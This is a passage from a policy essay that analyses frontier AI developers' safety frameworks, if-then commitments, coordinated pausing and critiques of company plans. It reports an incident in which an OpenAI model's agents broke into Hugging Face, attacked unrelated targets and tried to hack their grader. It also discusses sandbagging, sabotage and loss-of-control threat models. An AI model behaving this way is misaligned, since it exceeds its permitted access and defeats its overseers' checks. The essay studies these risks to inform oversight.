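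Proponents argue that public use exposes faults that private testing misses, because users try things that no tester thought of. If each release is only somewhat more capable than the last, its faults should be only somewhat worse, and the company can fix them before the stakes rise. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt, which is the benefit Altman stresses most. If a company developed AI in secret for five years and then released it, schools, courts, banks and the people who maintain the internet's software would have to adjust to five years of progress at once.

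Planning one step at a time has worked in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. The company's tests had missed how bad the flattery was, but users noticed almost immediately, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A planning team could have spent a long time on scenarios for 2025 without anticipating this problem.

GPT-2 is weaker evidence than Altman suggests, because it turned out to be harmless. Its slow release showed that caution was unnecessary for that model, but is little evidence of how much or how quickly a company would learn from releasing a dangerous one. However, Altman writes that release isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy, and OpenAI accepted in its 2024 statement that safety work might delay releases.

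The bigger limit is that the method works only when someone can notice and undo mistakes. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once a competent terrorist has them. Models can also be dangerous before release. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That may well be the right decision, but a company can't learn from how the public uses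 models it hasn't released.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Gradual release lets a company learn but gives it no rule for when to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to supply one in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer he wrote while at the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published it. The primer covers promises of the form "if a model has capability X, we will have safeguards Y in place, and we will delay if we don't". For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would first have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get that help. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, whose president he is married to, so he is not a neutral party on how well the idea has worked.

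Karnofsky started from the view that the models of 2024 were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but this could change quickly and unpredictably. Strict rules for every model would burden many harmless ones, while waiting for proof of danger might leave no time to respond. An if-then commitment requires relatively little until its condition is met, so people who disagree about the future can still agree on one. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a weapon can sign the commitment and expect never to have to act on it.

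If-then commitments avoid much of the trouble with forecasts. People who disagree about a precaution usually disagree about the probability of disaster. They can use an if-then commitment to postpone that argument until there is a model to test, when the probability may be much easier to estimate.

They can't postpone all of it, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose tests raise an alarm at capability level A, serious danger begins at level D, capability grows at rate r, and the safeguards take time B to build. The company is ready in time only if

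(D − A) / r > B.

If the alarm comes one model generation before the danger, a generation takes six months, and the safeguards take five, the company has a month to spare. If progress doubles in speed, a generation takes three months and the safeguards are two months late. So a company using this approach still needs to forecast r, but only months ahead, which is much easier than predicting the 2030s.

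Even that modest forecast proved difficult. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold safety buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods. According to its change log, Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. The company asked for informal estimates instead.

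A tripwire capability is one that should trigger a response the developer has prepared beforehand. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six candidates, ranging from helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon to automating AI research.

He also wanted companies to develop the commitments step by step. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he argued that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. AI companies release a rough product, see where it fails and improve it within months. If they waited for settled science before writing safety policies, the policies would come long after the models they were meant for.

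The comparison with products is only half convincing. Customers complain about a bad product and stop paying for it, but a weak safety policy annoys far fewer people, and the company that writes it can also soften it. Still, Karnofsky is right that companies should adopt imperfect thresholds now, because using them will reveal their flaws, and waiting until 2030 for perfect ones would be too late.

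### Inside a safety framework

Safety frameworks turn this idea into company policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. For the three leading developers, the relevant texts are these:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.
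- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from April.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this document, but it was still applying the framework in September, when it published OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and rated a model "Critical" for the first time, for its hacking ability.

The easiest way to see how they work is to follow one danger through all three. AI that automates AI research is the best choice, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner.

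A framework begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to disaster. In OpenAI's account, accelerated AI research produces new capabilities and risks faster than the company's oversight can find and fix them, and people may eventually lose control of the system. Anthropic gives a similar account and adds that automating AI research could by itself make the other threats it lists develop very quickly.

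OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The last criterion picks out harms that a company can't learn from by trial and error, so the framework covers the cases where the argument for gradual release is weakest. The "measurable" criterion is more awkward, since a danger can be serious long before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts some of those dangers, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, on a separate research list.

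Next comes the capability threshold. The three companies define it quite differently.

| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research-scientist agent; or, for several months, a new model generation in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 |
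| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None yet | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

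Google DeepMind's row gives the September 2025 wording. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 merged this category with the one for misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend).

By doubling, Anthropic means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power normally triples in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, it is 9 × 9 = 81 times. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. OpenAI's higher level requires five times the 2024 speed, unless the superhuman agent is developed first. A company whose progress had tripled in speed could therefore have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

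Anthropic's doubling test compares actual progress with its earlier rate, not with what the rate would be without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to a third of its old rate without AI tools, and the tools keep it steady. AI is then tripling the speed of research, but the test isn't met because actual progress has not sped up. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. This seems reasonable for that purpose, but a laboratory could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the test. Anthropic does have a separate threshold for models that it relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work.

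The company then has to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests that are easy to run, and sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached it. If it wants more evidence, it runs "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or outside testing. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the testers must work around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities.

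For automated research, none of this gives a clear answer. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models that Anthropic had in July, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The companies' rules also allow for prediction. Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling that the company observes or expects, and OpenAI's toughest rules cover models that it forecasts will become Critical. For this danger, "responding to measured capability" therefore slightly overstates the role of measurement, because the companies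 are responding to informed guesses about the next few months.

If the answer is yes, the developer must apply safeguards. At its lower level, OpenAI requires security strong enough to protect the model from theft. At the higher level, it requires a halt to further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this requirement from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced research thresholds, which makes sense because the danger would start inside the laboratory.

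Anthropic's policy has two columns for each threshold. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. For automated research, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for trouble, run ambitious security projects, examine its models' behaviour and inner workings, and publish the results with at least one outside review. The second column describes what the whole industry should do. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even top-tier states can't steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, can't either, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Because AI systems may by then be producing much of the safety evidence, analysts should consider whether the systems have manipulated it. The second column is far more impressive, but Anthropic says it can't commit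 to meeting it alone.

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the people who decide whether safeguards are good enough or the company should slow down also run the business that would lose money by slowing down. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose part of the board. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the same risks anyway. Google DeepMind added a governance section in version 3.1 of its framework, but the outside analysis calls it thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

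The last part is the exception clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

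Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither commitment covers the situation a planner would worry about most, in which a competitor with poor safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to, reasoning that careless developers would set the pace if only careful ones stopped.

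### Google DeepMind's assumptions

The frameworks specify what a company will do at each threshold, but they give no reason to expect that it will reach the thresholds one at a time with enough warning. Google DeepMind gives the fullest answer in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, April 2025), a long paper on preventing people from misusing advanced AI and preventing the AI itself from acting against its developers' wishes. Unusually for such a document, it states the assumptions about the future that its plan depends on.

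The case for planning one step at a time rests on five assumptions. Developers will keep using roughly today's methods, with more computing power and data. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, though it could plausibly be by 2030. AI that does research could speed up AI research, which could produce better AI that speeds it up further. Finally, progress will be approximately continuous, meaning that capabilities won't make large sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

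Because the dates are uncertain, the paper calls for an "anytime" approach, which a developer could put into effect quickly whenever it became necessary. A research programme that needs fifteen years would be no help if the dangerous model arrived in three. The paper mostly favours safeguards that fit into the way companies already train and run models, such as better human supervision with AI help, monitoring, and limits on what a model can access.

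This is a sensible way to limit regret, as Lempert's group uses the word. A developer that prepares early has something ready if AGI comes soon, and loses fairly little if it comes late. The drawback is that slower ideas get less attention. A completely different way of building AI might be much safer in the long run, but it will always look like a poor use of effort to someone who may need a safeguard next year.

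Continuity is the most important of the five assumptions. The paper acknowledges that if AI jumped in one step from chatbots to systems that could replace all human economic activity, its authors would very probably have missed some major problem. If progress is gradual, they can test each safeguard on a somewhat weaker model first and find out which of their beliefs were wrong. Iterative deployment and any threshold with an early warning also depend on this assumption.

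But the paper assumes that progress is continuous relative to inputs, not calendar time. If automated researchers do ten years' work in one, capabilities could advance enormously in that year without violating the assumption. A developer would still pass through every intermediate step, but might spend only a few weeks on each. In the formula above, continuity guarantees that there is a level A before level D, but it puts no limit on r. Developers might be able to train new monitors fast enough, particularly with AI doing much of the work, but boards, outside reviewers and legislatures would struggle to keep up.

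A company can also be surprised when progress is smooth, if it measures that progress badly. The Hugging Face break-in happened without a leap in capability because OpenAI was wrong about the capability that already existed. Bad measurement is probably a more common cause of surprise than a sudden jump.

### What the approach leaves out

Much of this resembles Dewar's assumption-based planning. Google DeepMind wrote down the assumptions its plan needs, and one of them, continuity, is both load-bearing and vulnerable in Dewar's sense. A capability threshold is a signpost, and a better one than most companies have, because reaching it has a set consequence. Anthropic's security projects are hedging actions, since the company started them before it was sure it would need them. Its lobbying for industry-wide rules is a shaping action. Like Dewar's method, the approach doesn't require people to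 agree on probabilities.

Dewar's method starts with the organisation's whole plan, whereas safety frameworks start with the model, so nearly all their signposts are facts about the company's own AI. Someone who applied Dewar's method to Anthropic would quickly find other load-bearing assumptions: that the company can tell how far behind its rivals are, that it can afford a long delay, that its best researchers won't leave for a competitor during one, and that the US government won't order it to carry on. Any of these could fail while every model stayed below its threshold, and the policy sets no signposts for them.

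The exception clauses do mention rivals, but applying them depends on knowing what those rivals have, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which of its situations applies. The clauses also don't account for how rivals might respond. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because a competitor had lower ones, the competitor might lower its own again. A wargame with someone playing the competitor would probably reveal this quickly. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the other developer slows such a race but doesn't prevent it.

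The frameworks cover politics even less. Governments appear in them mainly as recipients of advice, partners in testing and sources of legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. It is useful, but it deals with existing laws and doesn't plan for a government that wants to take control of a model or an election whose outcome depends on AI. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, but *Our principles* doesn't say what would mark the start of such a period or who would have to agree that it was over.

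The developers' plans also contain little about what happens after the last threshold. OpenAI's instruction at the Critical level is essentially to stop and work out what to do. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced the rewrite only after early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Anthropic has no threshold beyond automated research. Google DeepMind's paper stops at AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves superintelligence for later. It also excludes harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault, which include much of what a political planner would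 study.

Anthropic seems to have noticed part of the gap. Its October 2026 roadmap accepted that rules on releasing dangerous models may need a companion framework on the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). This would be a real change, because a company can't find the right speed by testing one model at a time.

People who favour planning one step at a time have a good answer to most of this. They can say that a detailed plan for the world after automated research would be fiction, and that the people who write the next version of the framework will know more and have better AI to help them. They are very likely right about technical safeguards. Nobody worrying about GPT-2 in 2019 could have designed useful monitoring for Astra. But some of the missing answers don't depend on what the next model is like. A company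 can settle today who has authority to stop a training run outside working hours, whom it would call in government, and how many months it could survive without a new product.

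## The case that developers can only plan together

A company that works out how many months it could survive without a new product may find that it couldn't wait long. While it waits, rivals can take its customers and its best researchers, and one of them may build a dangerous model anyway. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both arguing that developers could be cautious enough only if they all slowed down together.

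Amodei came to this view recently. In January 2026 he still thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on without the democracies, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

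### The staff letter

The next month, more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI advances so that safeguards can keep up.

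The open letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, and more than half of the rest at OpenAI. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

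The letter is good evidence that many insiders think their employers can't slow down alone. It is much weaker evidence of what those employers would do if they had tools for slowing down, since the signatories asked for the tools but nobody promised to use them. The lack of a commitment also made the letter easy to sign. Still, the tools have to exist before an emergency, so the request makes sense even for people who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary.

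### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the development of superintelligence might end. The Information first reported this in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) retells it.

One endgame is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would enforce safety rules, audit models before release and independently monitor every leading developer.

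Another is a joint research project. Altman called it the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, who had proposed an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The main laboratories would merge or pool their research in a single international consortium, which would supply models to participating countries.

In the remaining endgame, one company's AI learns to improve itself and makes the company so rich and powerful that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on), leaving its rivals short of hardware. Altman named this endgame after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist.

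Altman plainly rejected domination by one company, reportedly saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He seems to have favoured the inspectorate, but the evidence is weaker. The News International words the point carelessly, and only its reference to global regulatory oversight shows which path it means. Altman also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

The three scenarios leave out an obvious fourth, in which nobody wins and nobody agrees, so several companies keep racing for years. This is roughly the present situation, and Wack would have insisted on including it, if only to show managers what would have to happen for it to last. The reports also give no signposts. An employee who heard the briefing would have learned which scenario Altman hopes for, but not how to tell which one is coming or what OpenAI would do differently in each.

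### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI's public proposal followed on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that going beyond each successive capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

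"Evolving" means the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

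Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it. But they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they mention that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had already argued that month that laboratories could not address the risks alone and needed common standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

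Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That answer is respectable, but Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already given a similar one in 2023. They wrote that the public should set the limits and goals of such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. More than three years later, OpenAI still hasn't proposed a way for the public to set them.

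### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei urges every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had happened to them.

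Amodei also explains why he did not want a slowdown in 2023, when people proposed a pause. He thought nobody could have made good use of the time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This fits surprisingly well with planning one step at a time, because Amodei accepts that developers learn from the models they have and wants them to have time to finish learning before the next one arrives.

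His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
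3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to back this up. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider system for pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

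| | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | How far AI may exceed people | How fast AI may advance |
| **Condition for going on** | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Enough time to make models safe, with outsiders confirming it |
| **Who checks** | Not stated | Evaluators inside each company |
| **Who sets the rules** | Society, by some unspecified process | Legislators, and later an agreement between governments |
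| **Steps taken alone** | Paused training of its most capable models | Let in embedded evaluators |

The top row matters because a company could obey OpenAI's ceiling but approach it so fast that the safeguards for the next threshold might be late, or obey Amodei's speed limit and still eventually build something far beyond human control. The two proposals don't conflict, and they would work better together than either would alone. Amodei's is more useful at present, mainly because it makes somebody responsible for monitoring.

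Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Stephanie Chan, who signed the staff letter, listed Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says Hassabis also agreed with Amodei within hours of the September essay. The company's chief strategy officer and a vice-president for safety signed the letter too. These actions, and the condition about rivals in the company's 2025 safety framework, suggest sympathy among its leaders for acting together, but they fall well short of a commitment.

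### Why a cautious plan can fall apart

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although both would do better if they both cooperated. A small example with invented numbers shows when that description is right.

Two equally advanced companies, A and B, each decide whether to wait until their safeguards are ready or to race ahead. They compete for a market worth 100. If both wait or both race, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both wait, 20% if one races and 25% if both do. A disaster costs each company L, so that

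payoff = share of the market − chance of disaster × L.

Suppose first that L is 100, because each company counts only what it could lose itself. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| L = 100 | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 45, 45 | 0, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 0 | 25, 25 |

A does better by racing whether B waits (60 against 45) or races (25 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 25 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had waited. A cautious plan is unstable here even if both companies have adopted it and promised to keep it, because either can still gain 15 by quietly dropping it.

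Now suppose the companies also care about some of the harm to everyone else, and L is 300.

| L = 300 | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 35, 35 | −40, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, −40 | −25, −25 |

If B waits, A now prefers to wait as well. If B races, A still prefers to race, because waiting would give up most of the market and lower the chance of disaster by only five percentage points. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies want to be cautious, provided each can trust the other. If A thinks B will wait with probability t, waiting is the better choice when

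35t − 40(1 − t) > 20t − 25(1 − t),

which means when t is more than one half.

Talk is useful in this version. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. Common knowledge doesn't help companies in the first table, but it could raise t above the line for companies in the second.

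If L is more than 600, a company should wait whatever its rival does. Some leaders say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. A critic might say that if they really put that much weight on disaster, they should slow down even if no one else does.

Their best defence is that slowing down alone may hardly reduce the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25% whether one company races or both do. Then waiting alone isn't worthwhile, however large L is. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much danger a careful company adds by staying in the race. In its policy, Anthropic assumes that such a company adds little. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. If rivals are partly chasing the leader, they would slow down if it did, and restraint would achieve more than it does in the example.

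The example also assumes that the companies are exactly level. A company with a six-month lead can pause for most of that time without being overtaken, as long as it knows how big its lead is. Short pauses are therefore possible without an agreement. The case for acting together is much stronger for a slowdown of a year or two, which is what Amodei wants.

### What verification changes

Return to the first table, where promises are worthless. A and B agree to wait for two years, but A secretly races. If B never finds out, A gets 60 instead of 45. If B does find out, it starts racing too, and from then on A earns at the lower rate of 25. Assume that payoffs build up evenly over the two years and that A stays hidden for a fraction x of them. Cheating pays only if

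60x + 25(1 − x) > 45,

or x is more than 4/7. A would have to keep its secret for nearly fourteen months. An inspector who could reliably find it sooner would make the agreement stable without fining anybody.

The other way to deter cheating is to fine it. If the chance of getting caught is d and the fine is F, cheating stops being profitable when d × F is greater than 15. A fine a little above 30 is enough if the chance of detection is one in two. If the chance is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 150, which is more than the entire market is worth, so heavy fines can't make up for inspections that rarely find anything.

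Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties, while METR has no such power. Karpf is right about the difference, and Amodei partly conceded it when he called for legislation in November. But evaluators without powers could still do a lot of good if they could promptly tell rivals or a regulator what they found. They are no use for this purpose if they can report only to the company that let them in.

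Fourteen months is also too generous a figure for AI. If automated research compounds, a secret three-month lead might decide the contest, so evaluators would have to notice it within weeks. That is a strong argument for putting them inside the companies before any agreement exists, since they will need time to learn what normal work looks like. Inspection also puts trade secrets at risk, because people who can see enough to verify a slowdown can see those too.

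An agreement needn't slow everyone all the time. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. The developer would notify the others, who would also pause related work until all of them had adequate safeguards. This is an if-then commitment that several companies share. Its weak point is that a developer that finds a danger in its own model has to report it, knowing that the report will stop its work, so somebody else should probably run the tests.

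### Vagueness and self-interest

Downes, who writes mostly about online learning, dismissed OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is slightly overstated, because OpenAI presents them as a starting point, and people would fairly suspect a company that set the first limit alone of choosing a number that suited it. The second principle could be quite strict if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards. But OpenAI could have named a judge, or a way of choosing one, without knowing anything about future models, and until it does, only the people the limit is supposed to restrain can enforce it.

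Other critics think the proposals are too convenient for the companies making them. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that Amodei did not delay the company's share offering despite his concern. Trent thinks the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

Amodei acknowledges this fairly openly, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the example above, an agreement is possible because companies will accept a limit more readily if it lets them keep their position. That should worry everyone else, because a rule that slows all companies equally protects whoever is in front, and a smaller rival with better safeguards might never catch up. Amodei's motives don't settle whether a slowdown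 is wise, but they are a good reason not to let the companies write the terms.

Competition law raises the same problem, because it exists to prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even if they mean well. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest how to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The obvious compromise is for a government to set the limits after hearing from the companies. The staff letter suggests this approach, since its signatories asked the US government for help rather than for permission to make a private deal.

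An agreement among American companies may also be too small. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to an earlier version of Amodei's argument, argues that risks on the scale he describes require governance beyond any single coalition, with verification methods borrowed from arms control. If A and B in the example both wait while a third company of similar strength races, both are in the position of the company that waits alone.

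Amodei proposes seeking safety coordination with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may be true, but only for as long as the advantage lasts. Although the controls give American negotiators something to trade, they could also make Chinese leaders less willing to trust an American proposal to slow down.

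Mowshowitz is much less happy with Amodei's "race to the top", the theory that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. Amodei says he told new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that by racing to lead, Anthropic also induces others to race to superintelligence. Both effects are probably real. If Amodei is right about the first, a single company can change what its rivals do, which weakens the claim that developers can only plan together as an excuse for inaction.

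These plans now depend on a general agreement, an assumption that is both load-bearing and very vulnerable in Dewar's terms. Anthropic's hedge is the weaker set of safeguards that it plans to apply whatever its rivals do.

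## The case that the companies have no adequate plan

Without an agreement, each developer will have to rely on its own plans, which some critics think amount to very little. *AI 2040* makes this criticism most bluntly, saying that AI companies have "no remotely adequate plan" because they have convinced themselves that they can work out how to control superintelligence as they go.

The leading companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people, they expect to succeed within years, and some of their leaders think the result could kill everyone. Critics argue that these companies should therefore be able to explain how they will keep control of what they build, what would make them stop, and what they would do if they started to lose control. The critics have looked for this explanation and haven't found it.

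### Grading the companies' strategies

The most systematic search is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it isn't neutral. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But seven outside experts do the grading, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and send each company a survey. The experts grade the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades.

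One of the six areas is existential safety, meaning how well a company is prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Three of its four indicators cover the monitoring of AI inside the company, published safety research, and support for outside researchers. The other, "existential safety strategy", asks whether the company has published a detailed and credible plan. The institute expects such a plan to cover three subjects:

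- **Technical control.** The company should have a research agenda that is highly likely to solve the core problems of aligning and controlling superintelligence very soon. It should also be able to detect a misaligned system and stop it escaping, and have protocols for serious warning signs.
- **The transition.** The company should set clear criteria for halting development or release. Before it builds critically dangerous systems, it should have a roadmap to security that can withstand attacks by states.
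- **What comes afterwards.** The company should explain how it or society would govern superintelligence, how it would prevent insiders from using the technology to seize political power, and how people would share the benefits if AI took most of their jobs.

Nobody came close. The grades below are for existential safety as a whole, because the institute doesn't publish a separate grade for strategy.

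| Company | Grade | What the institute found on strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | No explicit strategy; dropped its promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | D+ | No explicit strategy; may relax its rules if a rival releases a dangerous system |
| Google DeepMind | D | No explicit strategy; its promise to put development on hold has disappeared |
| Meta | F | Has begun to address loss of control, but replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its top threshold |
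| Z.ai | F | Reports an internal strategy that it hasn't published |
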